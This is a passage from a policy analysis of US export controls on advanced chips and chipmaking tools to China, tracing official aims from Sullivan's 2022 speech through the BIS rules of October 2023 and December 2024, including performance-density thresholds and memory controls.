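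The Bureau of Export Administration, which later became BIS, gave its reasons with each change. Its *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999) said that computers of up to 6,500 MTOPS were so widely sold that they had become "uncontrollable". Its *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) called 28,000 MTOPS a "realistic and enforceable" level, repeated a promise to review the limits every six months, and said that the policy made American technology companies more competitive. Congress's audit office, GAO, complained in 2000 that it could not assess the July 1999 decision because neither law nor regulation defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable".

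Officials raised these limits mainly because they thought buyers could get the machines anyway, and did not tie them to a number of generations. A government that wanted the largest possible lead would have to do the same, since refusing to sell something the rival can buy elsewhere does not increase the lead. The rising limits are therefore weak evidence that earlier governments were satisfied with a small lead.

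BIS still used a sliding scale for computers in general after Sullivan's speech, which is consistent with the speech because he had rejected it only for certain key technologies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) changed the unit of computer performance to weighted teraflops, which count trillions of calculations. That year President Bush set the level for reviewing computer exports at 0.75 weighted teraflops, in a letter reproduced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *White House Announcement of February 3, 2006* (2006). A commenter on the October 2022 rule put the general computer limit at 29, "soon to be 70". BIS did not dispute the figures, but replied that this limit covers the combined performance of many chips, whereas the new AI limit covers a single chip.

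### Two generations behind in chipmaking

For chipmaking machines, however, GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that the government's practice was to keep China at least two generations, or about three to four years, behind the world's best chip factories. A generation meant one step down in the size of a chip's features, for example from 0.35 to 0.25 microns (thousandths of a millimetre). This practice is much closer to Sullivan's "couple of generations".

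No regulation mentioned the two-generation gap. GAO learned of the practice from the under secretary for export administration, who described it in March 2001 and confirmed it in January 2002, after leaving office. The Departments of Commerce, Defense and State responded to GAO's draft that it was wrong to assume this was the goal of US policy. But Commerce also wrote in its comments that it held certain exports to "two generations behind state-of-the-art levels".

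By then the practice was already failing. China's chip factories had been seven to ten years behind American ones in 1986. By 2001 they were only one generation behind, with the best of them making chips with 0.18-micron features when American factories had reached 0.13 microns. GAO found the same one-generation gap in 2008. The United States approved most licences to export chip-making equipment to China. The Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 33 countries discussed exports of arms and dual-use goods, did nothing to keep such machines from China, because no member except the United States saw China's purchases as a problem.

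So Sullivan dismissed as too modest a goal that the government had never written into its rules and had missed by a generation in 2002. This makes the new aim look more ambitious than it sounds in the speech, and it means the size of the "possible" lead depends heavily on other countries that sell chips and tools.

### How the aim reached the rules

The government had started restricting AI chips before Sullivan spoke. According to CSIS, it emerged on 1 September that Nvidia and AMD could no longer sell their high-end AI chips to China. The Commerce Department had told the companies by letter, and Chhabra said on 30 September that a public rule usually follows such letters. He said the restrictions fit the general approach of "maintaining technology leadership".

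Chhabra stated the aim more strongly than Sullivan did. He said the United States could no longer just stay a couple of generations ahead and had to "try to extend absolute advantage". He attributed the idea of absolute advantage to Sullivan, whose prepared text does not contain the phrase. "Extend" also implies a growing gap, whereas Sullivan's "maintain" allows a large gap to stay the same.

But Chhabra limited the aim to technologies that are hard to copy. He said controls make no sense for a technology that China could reproduce almost overnight, or for a product that a company in a third country would sell to China instead, because the American company would lose the business without any loss to China. His best example of something worth controlling was chip-making machines, because building them takes a great deal of time and money. BIS later described its October 2022 controls in similar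 terms, as covering "key gateway items" that Chinese organisations need and nobody makes in China.

Estevez was vaguer on 27 October. Citing Sullivan, he said the government was no longer trying to keep two generations ahead: "We're now just trying to keep ahead." On its own, that would be a weaker goal than the old one, since any lead would satisfy it. He was explaining how BIS had slowed China's efforts to build its own chip industry, so he probably meant only that there was no longer a target size for the lead. Still, Estevez, who was in charge of the rules, did not repeat the words "as large of a lead as possible".

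Estevez gave his most useful answer at the end of the event, when Paul Scharre of CNAS asked whether the limit would rise over time or stay fixed, since today's cutting-edge chips will one day be old. According to the transcript, Estevez replied, "We stand a floor, expect to be standing on that floor." If the limit stays at 4,800 while American chips improve, the gap between the best American chip and the best chip China is allowed to buy will widen every year. That fits the goal of keeping the largest possible lead, but it fits equally well with the goal of simply keeping China below a fixed capability.

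The rule stopped short of the largest possible lead. Ordinary Chinese buyers could still import chips just under the limit, whereas a government seeking the largest possible lead would have refused to export any chip better than China's own. BIS later relaxed the limit. In 2025 officials went back to measuring the lead in chip generations, and since January 2026 BIS has considered, case by case, exports of some chips that score more than four times the original limit.

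The public commenter who quoted the speech to BIS saw the October 2022 rule as a significant change of policy, and warned that the United States would struggle to keep "as large a lead as possible" if it acted alone and alienated its allies. GAO's 2002 findings support that warning. Estevez thought there was time to deal with the problem. He said the roughly eleven kinds of machine that BIS had restricted had no foreign competitors yet, and he expected an agreement with the Netherlands and Japan before any appeared.

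In October 2023, BIS replied that its controls were consistent with Sullivan's policy, citing the speed of technological advances that China could use for "the most sensitive national security activities" and for human rights violations. It also promised to keep reviewing the controls, including numerical limits that might need to be re-evaluated.

This reply is the best evidence that the speech states an aim of the rules. But BIS endorsed the policy in general and never said itself that it wanted the largest possible lead. It immediately returned to military uses and human rights, grounds that Congress allows. It also didn't promise to keep the limit fixed, although Estevez had seemed to promise that.

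In an interview published as *New Chip Export Controls and the Sullivan Tech Doctrine with Kevin Wolf* (Schneider and Zhang, 2022), Wolf, a lawyer and former BIS official who represents many of the affected companies, called Sullivan's speech "transformational" because it changed what national security means in export control. He thought this mattered more than the change in the number of generations. Since the 1990s, officials had usually looked for a direct link between a product and a weapon, such as whether a chip could withstand radiation or worked at a frequency used in military radar. Sullivan's reasoning relied on a less direct link. Modern weapons require advanced computing, which requires advanced chips, and these require special machines, software and people who know how to use them. Wolf compared this to the strategic controls of the Cold War and said that the October rule carried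 out Sullivan's instructions.

Wolf's reading helps explain why the aim includes no numerical target for the lead. Officials can stop controlling a part restricted for its use in missiles once better parts replace it, but if they control chips because almost everything else depends on them, there is no obvious level at which a smaller lead becomes safe.

### How the largest lead now could shrink later

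Sullivan also did not say over what period the lead should be as large as possible. CSIS summarised a common criticism of the September restrictions, that they help Chinese chip designers. Those companies could not compete with Nvidia and AMD on performance, so they had few customers and too little revenue to catch up. Once the US government blocks the American chips, Chinese buyers have to buy from domestic designers. On this argument, a ban that gives the United States the largest lead in 2023 could leave it with a smaller one in 2030.

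BIS accepted part of the argument, acknowledging that its restrictions might give Chinese suppliers an opportunity to fill gaps in the market. Estevez said that he would not discount Chinese ingenuity, and that BIS had restricted components for chip-making machines for this reason. The extra revenue from new customers helps Chinese companies less if they cannot get the tools to make better chips. The size of the later US lead therefore depends on how quickly China can learn to build those tools itself.

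### "Small yard, high fence"

Sullivan later summed up the controls as a "small yard" with a "high fence". The yard is the set of technologies that the government protects, and the high fence is the strict controls around them. He used the image in an April 2023 speech at Brookings (2023), where he called the restrictions narrow and rejected Beijing's description of them as a "technology blockade". In October 2024, he again presented the controls as limited and not meant to block China's growth (Sullivan, 2024, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Brookings Institution*).

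The slogan "small yard, high fence" is compatible with the aim of September 2022. A small yard means that the government controls few technologies, and it can still seek "as large of a lead as possible" in those. It can do so in advanced chips, for example, and still allow sales of aircraft, soybeans and chips for washing machines to China.

Over time, though, a small yard is hard to combine with the floor that Estevez described. As chips improve, a fixed limit on AI chips would cover more and more ordinary products, as the 1992 computer limit did. To keep the yard small, officials must eventually raise the limit, which returns them to a sliding scale.

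There was also pressure to extend the controls to new technologies. At the CNAS event, people asked Estevez about controls on quantum computing, biotechnology and AI software. He said that if he were a betting man he would put money on controls in those areas. He also said his review of policy towards China would be finished "when the Chinese change their behavior".

### Whether the real aim was to contain China's economy

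Chinese officials have never accepted that the controls are narrow. In March 2023 President Xi Jinping accused Western countries, led by the United States, of containing and suppressing China. On this view, the US government uses national security as a pretext for withholding chips to keep China from becoming a richer and more advanced economy.

Some Western critics make a more careful argument that does not depend on anyone having lied. Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Estevez that even if the goal is to slow China's military, a large effect on its economy is foreseeable and might exceed the effect on its military. He asked whether BIS weighed that. Estevez said it could be a consideration, but national security would override it.

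Supporters of the controls sometimes describe them much as critics do. Rasser and Wolf (2022), in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls*, defended them as part of an "unprecedented strategy to constrain China's technological ambitions". CNAS's *The Illusion of Controls* (2023), which was more sceptical, said the government had designed the controls to freeze China's advanced chip production and supercomputing.

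In the official reply, Estevez denied that the controls were about the "economic destruction of China" or that the government was seeking to separate the two economies. He added that nobody had ever asked him to balance his decisions against trade.

Several facts favour the official account. BIS aimed its tool controls at the most advanced factories, and Estevez said that China could keep making older chips, of 28 nanometres and above, for products such as washing machines and car airbags. Someone trying to cripple Chinese industry would be unlikely to exempt the chips that most of it uses. Wolf, who has read export rules for thirty years, found no sign in the October rule of a purely economic motive or a plan to separate the two economies broadly. The restrictions also cost American companies sales in China. That is good evidence against a plan to protect those companies, but weaker evidence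 against containment, because a government may accept lost sales to hold back a rival.

Other evidence favours the critics. Sullivan gave economic growth as one reason computing matters, and he described export controls as a way to impose costs. The aim he announced has no upper limit, so a purely civilian advance in Chinese chips would count against it as much as a military one. Wolf himself said that Sullivan's technologies were force multipliers for a competitive economy as well as for a modern military. Estevez's statement that he did not balance security against trade suggests that he was not pursuing commercial gain, but also that harm to China's civilian economy would not have stopped him.

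On balance, the record supports the claim that the government wanted to hold back China's advanced computing technology in general and accepted that this would harm civilian uses too. The evidence does not extend to the broader claim that it set out to hold back the Chinese economy as a whole.

The narrow scope of the controls offers China less reassurance the more important advanced computing is. Estevez called the affected part of the Chinese economy "a small sector", but Sullivan had argued in September 2022 that about eighty per cent of America's success would depend on twenty per cent of technologies, including computing. If he was right, a country denied only a few technologies could still lose a great deal of growth.

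## Restricting the training of frontier AI models: the October 2023 rule

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it was restricting AI chips because developers need them to train the most capable AI models, which China could use in war. Its reasoning a year earlier had been less specific, discussing AI and supercomputers together as two things that advanced chips make possible. The new preamble concentrated on training, and BIS rewrote the technical test to include chips that were good for training but that the first rule had not covered.

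### What BIS feared from frontier models

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that "advanced or frontier AI capabilities, such as large dual-use AI foundation models" were "particularly problematic". Developers train foundation models, such as those behind chatbots, on broad data and can then adapt them to many tasks. BIS said such models could help China design and use weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons, and could make military decisions faster and more accurate. In 2022, it had attributed these improvements in decision-making to advanced computing in general.

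Further on, BIS listed the "advanced warfare applications" for which it thought frontier models had the most potential:

- unmanned combat systems
- awareness of the battlefield, and decision-making
- operations across several domains, such as air, sea and cyberspace
- automatic target recognition
- autopiloting
- "missile fusion", a term BIS did not explain
- precise guidance for hypersonic weapons
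- cyberattacks

Some of these tasks need a large general model more than others. Planning an operation or breaking into a computer network draws on broad knowledge, and the Chinese military has requested command systems built on DeepSeek's large general models. A missile's guidance system has to react in a fraction of a second on a small computer, so a compact specialised program suits it better, though a frontier model might help engineers write and test that program. BIS cited no case of a frontier model doing any of the listed tasks.

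### Why training takes so many chips

A model consists largely of parameters, numbers that the developer adjusts during training. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, a word or part of a word, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and two trillion tokens of data would therefore need

6 × 100 billion × 2 trillion = 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations.

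If an A100 runs at 40 per cent of its peak speed of 312 trillion operations a second, one chip would need about 111,000 days to train the model. A developer with 100 chips would need three years, one with 1,000 chips 111 days, and one with 10,000 chips 11 days.

A limit on chips should hinder the training of frontier models much more than military projects that need only a few dozen chips. Once a model is trained, though, users can run a copy on far fewer chips. BIS's argument is therefore strongest if the Chinese military cannot get an equally good model elsewhere, for example by downloading one that a foreign company has published.

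### The A800 and H800

The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it reached the limits on both speed (total processing performance, or TPP) and data transfer. Nvidia responded with two chips for the Chinese market, the A800 and the H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with slower links to other chips. Both still exceeded the speed limit, but their links were below 600 gigabytes a second, so Nvidia could sell them in China without a licence.

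Slower links between chips lengthen training less than proportionally, because chips spend only part of each training step exchanging results. If a step takes 100 milliseconds, with 90 spent calculating and 10 exchanging results, halving the speed of the links lengthens the exchange to 20 milliseconds and the step to 110, so training takes 10 per cent longer. Developers can reduce this delay by letting chips calculate while they exchange data.

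BIS similarly wrote, without naming any product, that it had learned of chips not covered by the 2022 rule that had "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The House Select Committee on the CCP (the Chinese Communist Party) had complained in a letter that companies had found ways to keep legally supplying China with chips that train AI models efficiently. The committee wanted the government to lower the 600-gigabyte limit enough to stop "clever engineering".

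The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed the data-transfer condition entirely. If it had only lowered the threshold, Nvidia could have slowed the links again. Without the condition, any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence, however slow its links. In the preamble, BIS mistakenly wrote in answer to one comment that it was keeping the transfer rate. But the new legal test for AI chips has no such condition, and BIS announced its removal in the press release *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023).

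### Performance density and the two tiers

BIS also had to deal with chips with a TPP below 4,800, because a designer can get around a per-chip limit by dividing one chip into several. For example, instead of making one chip of 800 square millimetres with a TPP of 8,000, a designer could make four of 200 square millimetres, each with a TPP of 2,000. Each would be well below the limit, but a Chinese company could buy four times as many and train the same model, apart from the time lost exchanging data between chips.

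The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore added a second measure:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres.

A die is the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits. When BIS calculates performance density, it counts only the area of logic dies made with a process that uses non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind found in modern chips. A designer therefore cannot lower the density by adding cheap silicon from an older process.

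Dividing a chip does not change its density. The large chip in the example has a density of 8,000 ÷ 800 = 10, and each small one has a density of 2,000 ÷ 200 = 10. BIS set two tiers of restriction using both measures. For a data-centre chip going to China, they work as follows:

| TPP | Performance density | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
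| 1,600 to below 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | Notification |
| 1,600 to below 2,400 | 3.2 to below 5.92 | Notification |

The four small chips fall in the second row, so the designer gains nothing by dividing the large one.

A Chinese buyer can still replace a restricted chip with permitted ones if it pays for more chips or more silicon, so BIS's statement that the density measure "prevents the workaround" of buying more and smaller chips is too strong. A chip with a TPP below 1,600 is outside both tiers at any density, so the designer could divide the original chip into six with a TPP of about 1,333 each. The designer could also keep to four chips with a TPP of 2,000 each and make each one larger than 625 square millimetres, which brings the density below 3.2. Those four chips would take more than 2,500 square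 millimetres of silicon in total, over three times as much as the original.

### Lighter treatment for slower chips and gaming chips

BIS described the chips in the lower tier as less powerful, but still usable for training large AI systems "by a sufficiently well-resourced actor". It did not want to block all sales of them, so it created a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing. An exporter with a written purchase order notifies BIS, and officials from several agencies have 25 days to decide whether the sale can go ahead or needs a licence. The exception does not cover sales to military users or for military uses. BIS expected 3,000 notifications a year, compared with 200 additional licence applications.

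BIS treated gaming chips more leniently because it was mainly worried about data centres. If a chip is not designed or marketed for data centres, a company can sell it freely under this part of the rules as long as its TPP is below 4,800. At 4,800 or above, the company can use the notification procedure. BIS said it wanted to keep the new limits from covering more and more ordinary chips as technology improved. Buyers can still put gaming chips in data centres however the chips are marketed, which weakens the distinction, and BIS asked the public how to define it more precisely.

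BIS also asked for ideas about chips that could not work together in large numbers. As an example, it suggested a product with up to 256 AI chips that communicate quickly with one another, but whose connection to anything outside is limited to one gigabyte a second in at least one direction. Each device would carry a cryptographic key in tamper-proof hardware to prove to the others that it belonged to the set. BIS offered to consider exempting such products even if the chips inside exceeded the limits.

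This proposal is unusually good evidence of what BIS wanted to prevent, because the law did not require it. A developer with 256 A100s would need about 14 months to train the model in the earlier example, and could not shorten that by linking several sets together. Smaller projects would go ahead normally. But a weapons laboratory could run many of its simulations on 256 A100s, so the exemption makes sense only if BIS was mainly worried about large-scale training and relied on its controls on particular users and uses to deal with the laboratories.

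### Chips and data centres outside China

A Chinese company can build a data centre in another country, train a model there and send home the finished parameters, all without having the chips in China. BIS cited public reports that Chinese companies were buying restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad.

The October 2023 rule required a licence for sales anywhere in the world to a company if it or its ultimate parent was headquartered in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo. BIS explained that Chinese companies might otherwise continue "to train their AI models" on servers in other countries.

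BIS also extended the licence requirement to many countries that it had previously placed in groups of concern over national security or missile technology, because it was worried that buyers there would pass chips on to China. It adopted a presumption of approval for buyers in these countries if the country was not under an arms embargo and the buyer had no parent company in an embargoed country. BIS wanted to see where the chips were going without stopping most of the trade.

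BIS also tried to keep Chinese companies from designing their own AI chips and ordering them from factories abroad. It told factories to treat an order from a company based in China as a warning sign if the product would contain high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors. The factory would then have to establish that the product was outside the rule, or apply for a licence. The same day, BIS added two Chinese developers of advanced chips and their subsidiaries to the Entity List, 13 organisations in all.

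A Chinese company could still rent computing power over the internet from someone else's data centre, because this did not involve exporting a chip to the company. A commenter had warned that renting could undermine the 2022 rule, and BIS replied that it was "also concerned". But in 2023 BIS only asked for comments on what new rules might be needed, and on how a cloud company could tell that a customer was developing a dual-use foundation model.

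### Raimondo's explanations

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told reporters on a call that the new rule had the same goal as the old policy, to limit China's access to advanced chips that "could fuel breakthroughs in artificial intelligence" (Axios, *Biden administration announces new restrictions on exporting AI chips to China*, 2023). That goal is broader than the one in the preamble, since a breakthrough in AI need not be military. But on the same call she spoke of the harm AI could do "in the wrong militaries", and in the press release she said that the rules kept a "clear focus on military applications".

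Officials told reporters that they expected to update the rules at least once a year. These updates could help the limits keep pace with frontier AI, but they could equally be used to cover new products that got around a fixed limit.

Raimondo was blunter at a defence conference in California on 2 December 2023, saying, "We cannot let China get these chips. Period" (Martin, 2023). She criticised Nvidia for designing chips specifically for China after the 2022 rule. If a company redesigned a chip "around a particular cut line that enables them to do AI", she said, she would "control it the very next day". By then Nvidia had designed three more chips for China to fit the October 2023 limits, including the H20, which became the subject of a licensing dispute in 2025.

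Nvidia's redesigned chips were legal because they stayed just under the published limit, but Raimondo's warning meant that the limit was only a rough guide to what the government would tolerate. Taken literally, her standard would also rule out nearly all sales, because almost any graphics chip "enables" a buyer to do some AI.

She narrowed the standard nine days later, in a Reuters interview carried by the Cyprus Mail (2023). She said Nvidia "can, will and should sell AI chips to China" because most of them would be for commercial uses, but that it could not sell the most powerful ones, which "would enable China to train their frontier models". She said Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had told her the company did not want to break the rules and would work with the department. The same day, she told Bloomberg that the department was examining "every spec of every new chip", as reported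 in Caixin's *U.S. Is Looking Into AI Chips Nvidia Makes for China, Raimondo Says* (2023).

The Reuters interview is her clearest statement of the aim, and it fits the two-tier test better than her remarks in California. China could have chips for ordinary commercial AI, but not those it would need to train frontier models. In March 2024 she again gave the military reason, telling reporters in Manila that China could not have "our most sophisticated technology" for "their military advancement", according to Fortune (2024).

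### Two meanings of "frontier"

BIS did not define "frontier" in the preamble, and the word could mean two things. It could refer to the most capable models at a given time, in which case keeping China from training them would be a frontier-relative goal. Or it could refer to models with abilities that BIS considered dangerous, such as planning a cyberattack. Keeping China from training those would be a fixed-capability goal, because such a model would still be dangerous after someone trained a better one.

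Suppose only the best model of 2023 could do some dangerous task, but by 2026 dozens of ordinary models can do it. If BIS was concerned with the leading models, it could let China buy the chips needed to train a model like the one from 2023. If it was concerned with the dangerous task, it would have to keep refusing those chips, unless China could get such a model elsewhere and refusal no longer achieved anything.

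Most of the detailed wording in the preamble points to dangerous abilities. BIS repeatedly wrote of models "with capabilities of concern". When it asked for comments on cloud computing, it suggested identifying these models by thresholds for the number of parameters, training compute or amount of data, which would stay fixed until an official changed them.

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed five days after the rule's publication, supports the same reading. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) contains a definition of a "dual-use foundation model", which CNAS (2023) reproduced. Such a model:

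- is trained on broad data, generally with self-supervision, which means learning from the data itself without human labels
- has at least tens of billions of parameters
- is applicable in a wide range of contexts
- performs at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety, or could do so after easy modification.

This definition does not compare a model with the best one in existence, so a model that met it in 2023 would still meet it after better models appeared, unless people came to expect more of a "high level" of performance. The clause about modification also fits BIS's concern about civilian developers, because it covers a commercial model that someone could easily adapt for a dangerous task.

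The order's definition is only indirect evidence of what BIS meant, because BIS published its rule first. BIS also generally added "with capabilities of concern" to the term, whereas the order makes dangerous abilities part of the definition. The order covers risks to the economy and public health as well, beyond the military uses BIS listed. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, but the vocabulary remained in use. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 order created a category of "covered frontier models".

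Some evidence supports the other reading. A frontier ordinarily means the furthest point anyone has reached, and BIS could have written only of "dangerous" models if it meant only those. BIS also cited a US intelligence assessment that China wanted to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies, which is a concern about relative strength. It called its controls consistent with Sullivan's policy of keeping a lead. Raimondo's phrases, such as "most sophisticated" and "most cutting-edge", refer to the best chips of the day, which change as technology improves.

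In October 2023 BIS had little need to choose between limiting dangerous AI abilities and keeping the US ahead. If only the leading models had the abilities that worried it, both aims called for the same restrictions. The rule's preamble as a whole fits the first aim somewhat better, while Raimondo's public statements suggest the second. An official revising the limits a few years later would find no instruction in either source on which aim to follow.

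Even a firm decision to hold China below a fixed level of AI ability would not let BIS set a permanent limit on chips. A developer can train a better model with the same type of chip by buying more of them, running them for longer or finding a more efficient method. BIS might therefore have to lower its limits over time, as it did in 2023 when it extended them from 4,800 down to 1,600.

### The objection about civil uses

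A company can use the same chips to train a model for translation, drug research or online shopping. Fortune (2023) reported that China's Commerce Ministry called the controls "improper" and said they hindered normal trade and threatened supply chain stability. American commenters worried about competitiveness, telling BIS that companies reinvest their Chinese revenue in research, which helps them stay ahead of foreign competitors.

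BIS agreed that trade with China was important but repeated that military-civil fusion made purely civilian sales hard to identify. It said it had therefore adopted focused controls that restricted trade where necessary, "while not impairing trade for civil applications".

The first part of this reply is stronger for foundation models than it was for supercomputers. An exporter can ask whether a supercomputer will be used to simulate warheads or weather. But the developer of a general-purpose model may not know during training who will use it or for what, so even an honest answer about the purpose of the chips would not rule out military use. For example, a Chinese company could train a model for shoppers, and the army could adopt it a year later.

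Taken literally, BIS's claim that the controls do not impair civil trade is wrong, because the presumption of denial also covers civilian buyers. BIS did allow some civil trade in slower chips, through the notification procedure and the exemption for gaming chips. It also asked how it could change its definition of a supercomputer to exclude purely commercial data centres. But it offered no similar exception for a commercial company wanting to train a frontier model, and Raimondo told Reuters that those were the models she wanted to stop.

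## Slowing China's AI and its chip industry: the December 2024 rules

On 2 December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced new controls on memory chips and chip-making equipment. Its press release, *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024), gave two "primary objectives". The first was to slow China's development of advanced AI "that has the potential to change the future of warfare". The second was to impair its development of "an indigenous semiconductor ecosystem", meaning a home-grown chip industry. BIS had objected to Chinese production of advanced chips since 2022, but now it ranked holding back the chip industry alongside holding back AI.

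### Slowing and denying

Export controls meant to slow a rival succeed if the rival gets a technology later than it otherwise would have, while controls meant to deny it the technology succeed only for as long as the rival lacks it. If China would have built a military AI system in 2027 and the controls delay it until 2030, they have slowed China by three years but failed to deny it the system.

BIS did not estimate how long the controls would delay China, and any figure would be an estimate because nobody can observe what China would have done without them. BIS also named no date, and no level of AI or chipmaking at which it would be satisfied. Because a delay lengthens the American lead, the first objective is closer to a frontier-relative goal than to a fixed-capability one. It is not a fixed-lag goal, since BIS gave no number, and BIS did not say that it wanted the longest possible delay.

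Officials described the aim as prevention as well as delay. Matthew Axelrod, who ran export enforcement, said the purpose of the new Entity List entries was "to stop PRC companies from leveraging U.S. technology" to make advanced chips themselves. In the preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that its memory controls would "slow PRC attempts to indigenize advanced AI chip production", and a page later that they would prevent China from producing AI chips with such memory. BIS probably wanted to end the American contribution to China's advanced chipmaking and expected this to cause a delay.

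### Why AI chips need high-bandwidth memory

BIS pursued the first objective mainly by controlling exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM is a stack of memory chips placed right beside the processor and connected to it by thousands of tiny wires.

A chip running a language model has to read the model's parameters from memory again for each token it generates, so memory speed limits how fast it can write. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, sells two versions of its Ascend 950 with the same processor but different memory. According to the research group Epoch AI, the version with HBM reads 4,000 gigabytes a second and the other 1,600. With a model that takes up 80 gigabytes, the first can generate at most 50 tokens a second for a single user and the second 20. Operators reduce the problem by serving many users with each reading, but a chip with slow memory still spends much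 of its time waiting for data.

SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate the market for high-bandwidth memory. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* reports that Huawei bought most of its supply from Samsung, and cites an estimate that memory accounts for about half the cost of making an Nvidia AI chip. Because the Korean companies use American tools, BIS could reach them through a foreign direct product rule.

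For the limit, BIS defined a new measure:

Memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in gigabytes per second ÷ area of the stack or package in square millimetres.

Memory with a bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre needs a licence for China, and Chinese buyers face a presumption of denial. BIS noted that every HBM stack then in production exceeded this limit. A stack that delivers 400 gigabytes a second from 100 square millimetres has a density of 4. Dividing it into smaller stacks does not change its density, as with performance density. A licence exception with a ceiling of 3.3 lets American and allied companies send less advanced memory to packaging plants in China. CSIS mistakenly gave that ceiling as the limit above which memory needs a licence.

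BIS left out memory already mounted beside a processor because it considered the limits on finished AI chips sufficient. Nvidia could therefore keep selling its H20 in China with a generation of memory that Huawei could no longer legally buy for its own chips. This makes more sense as a way to hold back Chinese chip designers than as a way only to slow Chinese AI, since developers in China can run their models on an H20.

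### The harms BIS expected from Chinese AI

In the preamble, BIS wrote that large AI models can quickly condense masses of information into points a commander can act on, which might "alter the nature of warfare". It also listed mass surveillance, powerful offensive cyber operations, and lower barriers to non-experts developing weapons of mass destruction.

The last of these goes beyond the military uses BIS listed in 2022, and it fits less well with a policy aimed at a foreign government. The Chinese state already employs weapons experts, so it gains little from a model that guides beginners. The danger would come from other people using a Chinese model, for example after its developer published it for anyone to download, as Chinese laboratories often do. An equally capable American model would be just as dangerous if its developer published it. The danger depends on a model's absolute level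 of ability, so a larger American lead would not remove it.

Relative strength matters more in cyber operations, because defenders can use AI to find and repair the same weaknesses attackers look for. BIS listed both harms together and did not discuss whether they needed different limits.

### An independent chip industry as the threat

To justify the second objective, BIS wrote that China's leaders had sought an "independent and controllable" chip industry for decades, one fully within the government's control and not reliant on foreign suppliers. China also wants a world-class military by 2049, and state media had called chips the "main battlefield" of military-civil fusion. BIS concluded that an independent chip industry was a critical factor in reaching the military goal, and that the 2018 Act therefore allowed controls to hinder that industry.

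Most of this argument concerns advanced chips, whoever makes them. Chinese independence in chipmaking equipment adds a separate problem for the United States. A Chinese factory that runs on American machines needs American spare parts, software and engineers, which Washington can withhold in a crisis. Once China has its own machines, the United States loses that option, along with the legal basis for controlling the factory's products through foreign direct product rules. BIS did not say this explicitly, but it explains why independence itself would worry an export-control agency.

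BIS also complained that China was shaping the industry to its own benefit and that this hurt American and allied leadership in technology. This is close to an economic grievance. Congress did make technological leadership a matter of national security, but a government could make the same argument about Chinese cars or solar panels, and there is no obvious limit to the industries it could cover.

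In practice, BIS limited its controls to advanced chips. The second objective refers to the whole "ecosystem", but Thea Kendler, the official in charge of export administration, described the goal as constraining China's ability to make "the most advanced technologies" without unduly interfering with trade. The equipment rules mostly follow her description.

### Machines, software and companies

BIS had been restricting chip-making equipment since October 2022. It required licences for certain tools going anywhere in China, and for almost any American goods that the seller knew were going to a factory making advanced chips there. In October 2023 it listed more tools and extended the requirement to Macau and all countries under a US arms embargo.

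The December 2024 package added controls on 24 types of equipment and three types of software. BIS sorted the equipment by whether factories also need it for older chips. Tools made specifically for advanced chips need a licence for export anywhere in China, while tools also used in older factories need one only for particular companies or purposes. BIS moved seven kinds of tool from the stricter group to the looser one, including some less advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon with light.

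Many of the additions make it harder for China to make advanced chips with older lithography machines. China cannot buy the most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, so its largest chip manufacturer, SMIC, prints fine patterns in several passes. If a machine can print lines no closer than 80 nanometres apart, a second pass shifted by 40 nanometres halves the spacing. The passes have to line up almost perfectly, so BIS restricted instruments that measure the alignment. It also restricted software for designing chips to be printed in several passes and for correcting patterns before printing.

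BIS also added equipment used to make HBM. To connect the layers of an HBM stack, a factory etches narrow holes through the silicon and fills them with metal. BIS restricted machines designed to etch holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide, at more than 7 microns a minute and with less than 2 per cent variation. It believed that older chips do not need such holes.

Chinese companies had kept buying tools made outside the United States, so BIS also wrote two new foreign direct product rules. Under these rules, US law can cover a foreign-made tool if it contains even one chip made with American equipment. CSIS judged that BIS could conceivably use this to control every chip-making tool in the world, although BIS exempted exports from 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands.

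The 140 additions to the Entity List show the second objective most clearly. Most are Chinese toolmakers and their subsidiaries. Toolmakers build neither AI models nor AI chips, so the main reason to list them is to keep China from replacing foreign tools with its own. The additions included SiCarrier, a toolmaker that supplies Huawei, according to a Bloomberg report in Stars and Stripes.

But BIS left a large gap in the rules by deciding not to list ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), the Chinese company with the best prospects of making HBM. CSIS attributed this to CXMT's huge orders for equipment, which foreign toolmakers did not want to lose, and mentioned an unconfirmed report that Japan had argued against the listing. BIS did list another memory company, XMC, which CSIS identified as Huawei's main partner for HBM, but let it keep buying older equipment under a new licence exception.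 The exception required 45 days' notice of each shipment and yearly confirmation that XMC was not making advanced chips. BIS evidently wanted to impair China's chip industry, but also to limit the loss of American and allied sales.

### The limits on manufacturing processes

Whether a factory makes "advanced" chips depends on technical limits that BIS set in October 2022. It changed only the one for working memory (DRAM) in December 2024:

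| Kind of chip | Limit from October 2022 | Limit from December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 16/14-nanometre process or finer, or non-planar transistors | Unchanged |
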